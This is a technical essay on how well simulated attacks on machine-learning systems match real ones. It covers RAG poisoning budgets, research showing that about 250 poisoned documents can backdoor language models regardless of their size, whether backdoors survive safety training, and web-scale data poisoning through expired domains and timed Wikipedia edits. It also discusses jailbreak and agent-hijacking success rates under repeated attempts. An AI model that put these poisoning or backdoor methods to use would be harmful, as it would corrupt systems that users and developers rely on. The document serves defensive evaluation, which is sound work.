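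The attacker's budget should be measured in poisoned documents per target question, because their share of the whole collection is almost meaningless here. Suppose a help desk has 100,000 documents and the system passes the five best matches to the model. An attacker who adds five documents controls only 0.005% of the collection, but if all five rank highest for one question, the attacker controls every document the model receives for that question. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, reports that the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents per target question.

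The attack succeeds only if the search returns the poisoned document and the model then gives the attacker's answer, so the tester should record both steps. If 100 phrasings of a question retrieve the poisoned document 80 times and the model gives the attacker's answer in 60 of those cases, the attack success rate is 60% overall and 75% when the document is retrieved. A better search ranking could lower the overall rate without making the model more resistant to poisoned documents. As a control, the tester should ask the same questions with the original collection.

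A poisoned document can contain instructions or just state something false. A filter that looks for injected commands won't catch a false statement, so a test of retrieval should include both kinds of document.

### Counting poisoned documents in pretraining

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Earlier simulations of pretraining attacks let the attacker control a fixed share of the text, for example 0.1%. Souly and colleagues asked whether a fixed number of documents would be enough for an attack to succeed, regardless of the amount of clean text.

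The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of computing power. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half as much text and on twice as much, making eight combinations of model size and data. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, giving 24 configurations, and repeated each configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

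Souly and colleagues designed the backdoor to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and random tokens. They scattered these documents at random through the training data. They chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests can't be measured at that stage, since a model with no safety training obeys them anyway.

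They measured gibberish with perplexity, which is high when the tokens in a text are improbable:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p over all tokens)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to each token. The perplexity is 4 if every token has a probability of 1/4, and 200 if every token has a probability of 1/200. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was then noticeably degraded.

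The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. The models learned the backdoor after training on a similar number of poisoned documents, even though the largest had by then trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

### What this means for the poison budget

The poisoned documents in this experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares this fixed amount with the older practice of giving the attacker 0.1% of the data.

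| Model | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed to make up 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

For the largest model, a tester who poisoned 0.1% of the training data would simulate an attacker with about 155,000 documents, roughly 620 times the 250 that were enough. If that attack succeeded, the danger would seem remote, because few attackers could place so much text. Placing 250 documents where a developer will collect them is clearly much easier, though whether an attacker could do it is a separate question.

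A tester who extrapolates from a small model by share of training data can also overestimate how many poisoned documents a larger model requires. In the experiment, 250 documents were enough at both 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They made up 0.0035% of the smaller model's data, and the same share of the larger model's data would be about 5,400 documents. A tester should therefore set the budget as a series of document counts, such as 50, 100, 250 and 500.

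If the count stays about the same as models grow, a developer can run most tests on a small model instead of a large one. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If tokens increase in proportion to parameters, a run at 600 million parameters takes about 1/470 of the compute of a run at 13 billion. The developer could test many triggers and counts at the small size and repeat only a few at the large one.

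However, an attack can need more than 250 poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. When they varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended mainly on how many the model had seen. But it needed more of them when they were packed densely into the same batches, the groups of examples that the model processes before each parameter update. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. In one test with batches of 1,024 examples, all of them poisoned, the attack worked well after four batches, or about 4,100 poisoned examples.

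### Fine-tuning experiments

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Varying the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Another language model judged whether the answers complied with the requests.

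They fitted a formula to these results:

attack success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the fine-tuning set and β is the number of poisoned examples. As β grows, 0.86^β shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 86%. The number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate rises extremely slowly with n. To reach 80%, the formula requires about 30 in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the data about equally well, so it is unsafe to extrapolate from this one beyond the range they tested.

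They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service, using the German backdoor. Whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

The training settings had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) by a factor of 16 cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The order of the data also mattered. Poison worked best when it was spread evenly through the Llama training. When the learning rate fell steadily during training, poison placed at the end had almost no effect because the last updates were small.

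### Whether the backdoor survives later training

A developer rarely releases a model straight after pretraining, so a backdoor planted then has to survive later training. Souly and colleagues continued to train their poisoned Pythia models on clean text and found that the German backdoor faded slowly. The rate depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data, but three mixtures were too few to find a pattern. In one run, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop of the same size takes several times as much training as the last. Clean training in that run also quickly stopped the model from reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which makes the backdoor harder to find by accident.

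The backdoor was less durable in fine-tuning. When Llama was trained on all the poisoned examples first and then on about 100,000 clean ones, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero.

Souly and colleagues also simulated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. Training GPT-3.5-turbo on 100 examples reduced the attack success rate to below 30%, and training Pythia brought it close to zero. These results are encouraging, but the examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. Real safety training also opposes many harmful behaviours, such as helping with crimes, but it may do little against a backdoor that nobody thought to train against.

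The wider evidence on whether backdoors survive later training is mixed. Souly and colleagues cite work by Zhang and others in which backdoors planted during pretraining mostly survived if they made the model produce gibberish, but mostly did not if they unlocked harmful answers. They also cite experiments at Anthropic in which backdoors planted after pretraining survived safety training, particularly in larger models. A developer can reduce the uncertainty by measuring each backdoor after the poisoned stage and again after all the later training that the product normally gets.

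### Disagreement over how far the result reaches

Later papers differ on how far the finding generalizes. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* presents it as a general rule that success depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than the poisoning rate. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) is more cautious, noting that the models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones and that the backdoor only produced gibberish. The result makes poisoned training data a more plausible threat, but it doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

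The cautious reading fits the evidence better. A model may need more examples to learn a complicated behaviour than to learn to write nonsense, and Souly and colleagues leave that question open. The rule also does not apply to every attack on classifiers. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests, the convex polytope attack did worse on a larger training set even though the number of poisoned images had grown in proportion.

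*PoisonForge* (2026) tests more varied behaviour but doesn't settle the argument. It fine-tuned 12 open models with 1% of the data poisoned, so that they gave biased answers on chosen tasks. In their most vulnerable setup, 11 of the 12 had attack success rates above 70%. The bias spread to other tasks less than 0.5% of the time, and scores on standard benchmarks fell by at most one percentage point. The design of the poison, including how long the poisoned answers were and how often the planted content appeared in them, mattered more than the size of the model.

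PoisonForge can't show whether the count or the share of poisoned examples was responsible, because it kept the share at 1%, apart from a preliminary test at 2%. In a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, 1% is 100 poisoned examples, more than were needed for the German backdoor. An experiment to separate the two would vary the amount of clean data and the number of poisoned examples independently, and would use a behaviour more complicated than gibberish. Four set sizes, five poison counts including zero and three seeds would take 60 fine-tuning runs for each behaviour, which is feasible for a model of moderate size.

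## How closely simulated attacks resemble real ones

A simulated attack can be a sound experiment but impossible to carry out against a system in use. A simulation can also leave out crude tricks that work. Its realism depends on the access and knowledge it assumes the attacker has, whether the altered data could exist outside the simulator, and how much effort the attack would take.

### From altered features to working programs

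Many evasion simulators only change a list of numeric features, but a real attacker needs a file that runs or a web page that loads. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls these lists the feature space and the real objects the problem space. The two are nearly the same for images, because an attacker can set any pixel to any value. They differ for software, because no general procedure turns an altered list of features back into a working program.

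The earlier classifier gives each item the score 2x₁ − x₂ and calls it malicious when the score is above zero. Suppose the items are programs, x₁ measures suspicious code, and x₂ measures ordinary code, both on a scale from 0 to 1. PGD got a malicious program past this classifier by moving it from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.3, 0.7). An attacker who can add code but not remove it can't lower x₁. Even if he raises x₂ to 1, the score is still 0.2, so the classifier blocks the program.

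Changes to a program also have side effects. Pierazzi and colleagues write the features of the altered program as

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where z is the original program, T is the set of changes made to it, and φ is the procedure that extracts the features. The original features are x, the intended change is δ, and η is everything else that changed along the way. Suppose a malicious program is at (0.4, 0.4), with a score of 0.4. Adding ordinary code that raises x₂ by 0.5 should bring the score down to −0.1. If that code needs a library that also raises x₁ by 0.1, the score ends up at 0.1 and the program is still blocked. Side effects can also help the attacker, but he usually can't calculate them before he builds the program.

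Pierazzi and colleagues say that the designer of such an attack should state four constraints:

- Available transformations: what the attacker can add, remove or edit.
- Preserved semantics: what the altered object must still do, and which tests show that it does.
- Plausibility: whether it would look genuine to a person who inspected it.
- Robustness to preprocessing: whether the change survives steps such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

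The malware company's specification already covers the first two. The company would still have to check whether an analyst would notice the added bytes and whether those bytes survive any clean-up before classification.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real evasion requires a successful change of features within the same constraints, but that such a change doesn't guarantee a real evasion exists. A successful attack on features alone may therefore be a false alarm. A failed one is reassuring only if the simulator searched thoroughly and its limits allowed everything a real attacker could do.

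The paper's own attack on Android malware detectors shows how those limits can mislead. It used about 170,000 apps, a tenth of them malicious. The attack first collected pieces of code from harmless apps, five for each of the 500 features that counted most towards "harmless", and measured each piece's side effects by inserting it into a nearly empty app. It then added pieces to a malicious app, starting with those that lowered the detector's malware score most, until the detector classified the app as harmless. The added code never ran because it sat behind a condition that was always false, but this was hard to detect with automated analysis.

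The attack succeeded on every app that the modification tool could process. Inserting the borrowed code usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes. The attack also defeated Sec-SVM, a hardened detector that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. One piece of borrowed code changes many features at once, so a test that limits the number of changed features makes Sec-SVM look much safer than it is. The apps that evaded Sec-SVM had overall statistics similar to those of the apps that evaded the ordinary detector.

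These results are for an attacker who has full knowledge of the detector, and they exclude apps on which the tool crashed. Pierazzi and colleagues checked that the altered apps installed and ran, but not that every function still worked. The attack would not work against a detector that monitors what an app does, since the added code does nothing.

### Road signs and faces

When an attack uses a physical object, changes in distance, viewing angle and lighting also affect whether it works. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt and colleagues designed black and white stickers to work despite these changes and put them on a real stop sign. The classifier gave the wrong answer they had chosen in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving vehicle.

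Their target was a classifier, which names the sign in a picture. Vehicles more often use object detectors, which first have to find the sign in a larger scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection the same year. But NIST describes a later attack, ShapeShifter, that was designed for object detectors, and a review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), also lists detectors as vulnerable. Even a misread frame may not cause an accident, because a vehicle may combine many frames with a map before it acts.

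The object an attacker alters also determines what access he needs. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an attack that puts a dotted sticker on the camera instead of altering the road sign. The attacker has to reach the camera but doesn't have to tamper with every sign.

Researchers have fooled face recognition with specially printed glasses frames, but real fraudsters have used simpler methods. NIST reports that in the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks it ran for US state agencies. The people behind these attempts wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of other people. Many simulations would not have included any of these methods, because they test only small changes to a photograph of the attacker.

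### What phishers were found to do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that simple tactics are generally enough for attackers. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, and found no case that involved gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning to judge images of web pages and sends uncertain cases to human analysts. According to NIST's summary, they identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain samples. The phishers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the images, and there was no sign of optimisation.

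Apruzzese and colleagues give a different total in their slides, about 9,000 uncertain samples in July 2022 alone. They add that most of these were unlike anything in the training data, and that the team looked closely at only a small subset of the rest. The 100 examples therefore show what some phishers do, but they can't be used to estimate how common deliberate evasion is.

The sample could also be missing the most successful attacks, including any that used gradients. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how a commercial detector of this kind works. It compares each page with the sites of well-known brands, blocks the page if its confidence of an imitation is high, lets it through if its confidence is low, and queues the cases in between for an analyst. A page altered well enough to lower the detector's confidence into the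 low range would never enter the queue. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that real attackers may compute gradients and that nobody has yet been able to prove it.

The usual tests miss crude methods such as cropping and masking. These can change some pixels by their full range, so a simulator limited to changes of 8/255 per pixel will never produce them.

A phishing page that evades the detector must also fool the person who sees it. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people screenshots of phishing pages that had evaded the detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some well-made pages fooled most participants, even those with IT expertise, while most people easily recognised others as suspicious. A simulator that counts every page that evades the detector as a successful attack therefore overstates the harm. An alteration that hides a brand from the detector may also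 make the page less convincing to people.

### What evasion attackers know and what they spend

*Mitigating Adversarial Gray-Box Attacks Against Phishing Detectors* (2022) places most real attackers between full knowledge of the target system and none. In network intrusion detection, attackers may know almost nothing about the target. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), outsiders can't obtain the gradients, the systems aren't built to answer their queries, and the features of network traffic constrain one another. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) makes a similar case, especially for models that change over time.

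Even an attacker who can send queries may learn little from them. Facebook's spam detector, one of Apruzzese and colleagues' case studies, has four layers that combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, so few events reach the deep learning model in the last layer. The detector's response depends on several layers and isn't immediate, so a spammer can't easily tell which change helped. A simulator that sends 1,000 queries straight to the last model leaves out most of what makes the real attack difficult.

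The number of queries is also a poor measure of effort. In a 2021 competition to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 and the third-placed team 608, yet the third-placed team was the first to submit and the winners were the last. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than an attack algorithm. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour.

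Estimates that leave out labour understate how hard an attack is for the first person to build. The omission matters less for everyone who uses the tool afterwards. Pierazzi and colleagues needed program-analysis software and considerable expertise to build their system, but it could then alter thousands of apps in a few minutes each.

### Getting poison into a web-scale dataset

Most poisoning simulators start with the poison already in the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could put it there.

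Carlini and colleagues describe an attack they call split-view poisoning. Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, and users must download the images themselves, perhaps years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one can serve different images from the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues identified the expired domains that were for sale and ranked them by images per dollar. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset in the study for no more than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, which lists 408 million images, 0.01% is about 40,800 images.

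"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports a test of whether anyone would download poisoned images. The researchers bought six domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

Researchers tested a poisoning attack on their own copy of the LAION-400M image dataset. The attacker in this scenario can't change captions, so the researchers chose images whose existing captions suited the attack and whose domains would cost at most $1,000 in total to buy. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of trials. In a second experiment, the attack made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

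The other method, frontrunning, exploits the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots. Many datasets use these snapshots, which Wikipedia takes twice a month by going through its articles in a predictable order. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit made just before an article's turn stays in the snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues could predict an article's turn to within about 30 minutes in most cases. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the English Wikipedia, and a median of 8.2% across the other languages they studied. They made no edits themselves, and they expect bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

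A simulation can overstate the share of training data an attacker could poison without overstating the danger. The smallest share in Khan and Abusaqer's study, 5%, would be about 20 million images in LAION-400M, far more than the 40,800 that $60 buys. But 40,800 images is about 40 times the number that worked in Carlini and colleagues' test, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to poison a language model.

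Access can also change after a study appears. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six now publish hashes, which are short codes computed from each image's exact contents. Software that checks the hashes can reject any picture that has changed since the maintainers listed it, but this also excludes pictures that websites have resized or recompressed for harmless reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes. An owner who simulates this attack should therefore base the poison budget on how the training data were downloaded.

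### When the simulated attacker controls too much

Simulations of attacks on federated learning, where devices send updates to a shared model, can assume that the attacker controls an unrealistically large share of the devices. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar et al., 2021) addresses this problem in its critical evaluation of poisoning attacks on federated learning in production. If a simulation has 100 devices that all take part in every round of training, an attacker who controls 10 of them supplies a tenth of the updates each time. In a service with 10 million devices, the attacker would need to control a million to have the same share.

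An attacker with 100 devices in that service would have very little influence. If the server picks 1,000 devices at random for each round, it would pick one of the attacker's about once every hundred rounds, and that device would supply only one of the round's 1,000 updates. The simulation may also let the attacker write the update directly, which in practice requires control of the software on the device. An attacker who can only feed the device bad data has less control over the update it sends.

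Testers make the opposite error when they treat accounts as independent contributors although one person controls many of them. The malware company avoids this by counting all of the attacker's accounts together.

### Attempts, effects and harm

Evidence from outside the laboratory is easier to judge if it shows whether an attack was only attempted, affected the system, or also harmed someone.

| Case | Attempt | Effect on the system | Harm |
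|---|---|---|---|
| ID.me fraud, reported in 2022 | A New Jersey man used wigs and fake driving licences | ID.me verified the licences | Part of an alleged $2.5 million benefit fraud |
| Phishing pages, 2022 | Phishers cropped, masked or blurred images | The detector was uncertain | Not measured |
| Proofpoint and Cylance | Researchers attacked the products | Evasion succeeded | No resulting attacks in the wild, according to NIST |
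| Microsoft's Tay chatbot, 2016 | Twitter users fed it abusive material | It produced racist tweets | Public backlash |
| Expired image domains | None found | Shown only on the researchers' own copy | None known |

The attack on Tay is the only real poisoning attack in the table. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites it as an example of what ordinary people can do without an algorithm. The chatbot learned from its conversations as they happened, so its users had direct access to the training data.

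To check whether anyone had already bought expired domains to poison a dataset, Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for domains that had changed both owner and images. They found one, which its new owner was using to show advertisements. Raff and colleagues also point to a 2022 survey of poisoning attacks by Wang and colleagues that listed no real-life examples. Both the search and the survey are too old to cover attempts made in 2025 or 2026. A lack of known incidents is also weaker evidence of absence for poisoning than for evasion, because the victim may never notice a backdoor.

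Practitioners have mostly not treated these attacks as urgent. When Kathrin Grosse and colleagues surveyed people who work with machine learning about how they secured it, one replied, "Why do so?" Raff and colleagues cite another survey, of 28 companies, in which only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models. Grosse and colleagues later compared the attackers assumed in research with practice in *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). Low concern can be reasonable at a factory that trains a model on its own sensor data and shows the output only to its own staff, since outsiders have little to attack. Such low concern is harder to justify at a company that trains on files from strangers.

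### Whether to test for the worst case

Raff and colleagues think that most companies have no immediate need for models that withstand worst-case attacks, and they support this with a simple calculation. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of its inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making it robust. Suppose every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong no more often than others. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is worth having only when

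z < A × p

With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the company benefits from a robust model only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. The robust CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel compared with ordinary models of similar design were 7.6 points less accurate on average, so they would be worth using only if attacks made up more than 8% of inputs. The calculation leaves out the computation needed for training, which Raff and colleagues put at 100 to over 1,000 times the usual amount.

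The result depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary error, as they acknowledge. If an attack costs 100 times as much, the same 1% of attacks would justify losing up to about 48 points. The share of attacks can also change, since criminals repeat what works. They may be using crude methods today only because they don't need better ones yet.

A worst-case test can also represent a patient attacker who never computes a gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who follows much the same search as a gradient attack but picks the changes to try at random. This attacker would presumably need more attempts but could end up with a similar file.

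The main reason to keep worst-case tests is that, as Athalye and colleagues argue, a defence has to withstand attacks that people may develop later as well as those that exist. A test built from last year's phishing pages can't show whether it will. In the stop-sign dispute, for example, the finding that detectors weren't fooled applied to one attack, and researchers then designed others to target detectors.

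A worst-case test covers only the worst case within its own limits. An attack with full knowledge of the model and a budget of 8/255 is extremely strong in one respect, but it still can't crop a picture. The test's result may not hold if attackers later use a kind of change that the budget excludes. Apruzzese and colleagues add that a defence can be worth having even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, since they are more common.

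For evasion, the evidence favours starting with crude attacks on the whole system that need few resources. Phishers and fraudsters are known to use them, and FRAME ranked trial and error highest for an email filter. Worst-case tests are then most useful where a single successful attack would do serious harm. The case for testing before any known incident is stronger for poisoning, because an owner can block a new kind of phishing page the day after it appears, but poison that entered a data snapshot years ago may already be in the model.

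The table sets out where each class of simulator tends to err.

| | Evasion overstates the threat when it | Evasion understates it when it | Poisoning overstates the threat when it | Poisoning understates it when it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Sends unlimited queries straight to one model | Ignores other ways in, such as the camera | Gives the attacker a fixed share of a huge dataset | Ignores expired domains, timed edits and multiple accounts |
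| Knowledge | Reveals all the parameters | Leaves out expertise in phishing or fraud | Reveals private training data and settings | Treats a public list of training sources as secret |
| Validity of the altered data | Changes features in ways no working file could match | Forbids large changes such as cropping or added code | Lets the attacker choose captions or labels he can't control | Assumes that undoing an edit also removes it from snapshots |
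| Effort | Leaves out the labour of building the attack | Ignores that one tool can serve many attackers | Leaves out the cost of obtaining devices or accounts | Assumes that useful amounts of poison are expensive |

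## What the two sets of results do and do not show

In both evasion and poisoning tests, a successful simulated attack proves that the system has a weakness under the threat model the tester chose. A failed attack proves much less, because another attack might have worked. The two kinds of test measure different things and usually involve very different numbers of trials, so an owner can't tell which threat is greater by comparing the tests' scores.

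### Evidence from success and failure

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, finds the same asymmetry throughout computer security, where people can observe that something is insecure but never that it is secure. He reports using a six-character password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which may mean that the password is strong enough or that nobody has tried to guess it.

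NIST describes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once. How often that would happen in use is harder to say, because the competition's success rates depend on who took part and which scenarios the organisers chose. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish between testing whether an attack can succeed and estimating how often it does. One genuine success is enough for an "existence proof", but a success rate is meaningful only as an estimate for a defined population of attacks, which the threat model has to specify.

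A success also depends on the powers the tester gave the attacker. Herley points out that observation can reveal an underestimate of those powers but not an overestimate. A real attack may disprove the malware company's assumption that outsiders can't learn its detector's parameters. But if the company assumes that they can, no observation will show that it was too pessimistic, because the attack may not have happened yet.

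*Guarantees in Security* (2024) suggests that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. This works best when the claim is narrow, such as "None of 300 blocked programs got past the detector using this attack, with 10% added to the file size and 1,000 queries per program." The next tester can see what to try differently, whereas "The detector is robust" is too vague to revise. A narrow claim also makes a weak attack easier to spot, and Cinà and colleagues warn that any certificate based on a flawed attack may be invalid.

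### Why the two results don't share a scale

Suppose a model has a robust accuracy of 60%, or a 40% error rate under evasion attack, and a backdoor attack on its training process succeeds 90% of the time. The two rates aren't comparable because they are measured under different assumptions about what the attacker can already do. The 40% applies if the attacker can only change an input, which anyone who can submit a file can do. The 90% applies once the attacker has got examples into the training data, which may take months of preparation or be impossible.

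Even two attacks on the same finished model can have success rates that aren't comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which one attack on a language model succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first attack produced 392 responses to choose from for each request, and the second produced one. If each response had a 1% chance of being harmful, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of the 392 was harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

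### How many independent trials there were

If an attack has a true success rate of p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. They warn against concluding from so little data that a treatment is harmless. The same formula applies to attacks that never succeed. The last column assumes four GPU-hours per training run, as in the earlier estimates.

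| Independent trials, all failures | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Cost if each trial is a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 20 GPU-hours |
| 8 | 31% | 32 GPU-hours |
| 29 | 10% | 116 GPU-hours |
| 59 | 5% | 236 GPU-hours |
| 300 | 1% | 1,200 GPU-hours |

For the malware company's 300 evasion attempts, the formula gives the limit of about 1% mentioned earlier. The poisoning test has only five models at each budget, so if none of them learns the backdoor, the limit on the chance that a training run produces a model with the backdoor is about 45%.

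The company tries the same 300 programs on each of five poisoned models, but the 1,500 tests are not independent, because each model's results all depend on whether it learned the trigger. Suppose poisoning implants the backdoor in 20% of training runs, and 95% of triggered programs then get through. The true success rate is 19%, but there is about a 33% chance that none of the five models has the backdoor. In that case the company would see almost no successes in 1,500 tests, and treating them as independent would give an upper limit of 0.2% on the success rate.

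Evasion tests can have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the 300 programs are variants of 30 malware families, and an attack tends to work on a whole family or not at all, the effective number of trials is closer to 30 and the limit is closer to 10%.

The formula also gives a lower limit on the true success rate of an attack that works in every run. If a backdoor works in five runs out of five, the pipeline can clearly learn it, but the true rate could be as low as 55%. With eight out of eight, the lower limit is 69%. More than half of Xu and colleagues' gradient-matching attacks on plane images worked in all eight training runs, and the true rates for some of those may be well below 100%.

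These limits apply only to the attack that the tester ran, on targets like those in the test. When a study finds no side effects, the medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search was, and how many patients it covered for how long. The formula accounts for the number of patients, but no formula accounts for the thoroughness of the search. A badly tuned attack that fails 10,000 times will produce a very low limit even if a better-tuned one would succeed.

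### What happens when attackers try again

An attack that succeeds 2% of the time looks weak. If the attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰⁰ = 87%

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened in earlier attempts. Many real attacks don't meet that condition. A classifier with no randomness gives the same answer every time it sees the same file, so submitting one altered file 100 times amounts to a single attempt. The owner may also block the account after the tenth failure. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts.

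The chances may also differ between targets. An average of 2% can arise in several ways.

| How the 2% average arises | Share of programs that get through within 100 attempts each |
|---|---|
| Every program has a 2% chance per attempt | 87% |
| One program in ten has a 20% chance, the rest have none | 10% |
| One program in fifty always gets through, the rest never do | 2% |

Tests by the US AI Safety Institute show a sign of such differences. According to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, repeating each attack several times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success on every task, two attempts would already have given 82%, so some tasks were probably much harder to attack than others. The institute's successor at NIST recommends testing several attempts and looking at results for separate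 tasks as well as the total.

A tester can measure the spread directly by attacking each target many times. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, make a set number of attempts on each harmful request and fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the requests' chances of success. They then extrapolate from n attempts to a larger number N:

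success within N = 1 − (1 − success within n) × (n/N)^α

The value α comes from the fitted curve and is small when many requests have chances of success very close to zero. If 40% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.6 × 0.1^0.3, or about 70%. In their tests, forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that, of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, the one with the lower success rate on the first attempt was ahead by the fifteenth. The curve applies only to the requests and attack it was fitted to, so a tester has to fit it again if either changes.

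Repeating a request can expose failures even without an attack method. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests in their original wording to Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. With one response per request, none succeeded. With 100 responses per request at an ordinary randomness setting, 25 succeeded according to a language model acting as judge, and all 50 succeeded according to a program that only looked for phrases of refusal.

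The large difference between the two judges is a reason for caution about repeated attempts, since each one gives a judge another chance to count a harmless response as a success. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100, if its errors are independent. Some of Llama 2's responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request, and the program counted them as successes because they contained no refusal. Nguyen and colleagues hadn't established the accuracy of the language-model judge either, so the figure of 25 is also uncertain.

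Some attackers need an attack to work every time, so *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if every attempt on it succeeds. An attack that works 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten independent attempts, but has only a 35% chance of succeeding in all ten. Counting a request as broken after one success suits a fraudster who can retry for free, while requiring every attempt to succeed suits an attacker who gets a single chance and wants a dependable attack.

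### Comparing expected losses

An owner who wants to compare evasion with poisoning needs a common unit, and the obvious one is money. The following figures are invented.

| | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| How often the attacker gets the opportunity | 1,000 attempts a month | 1% chance a year of access to the training data |
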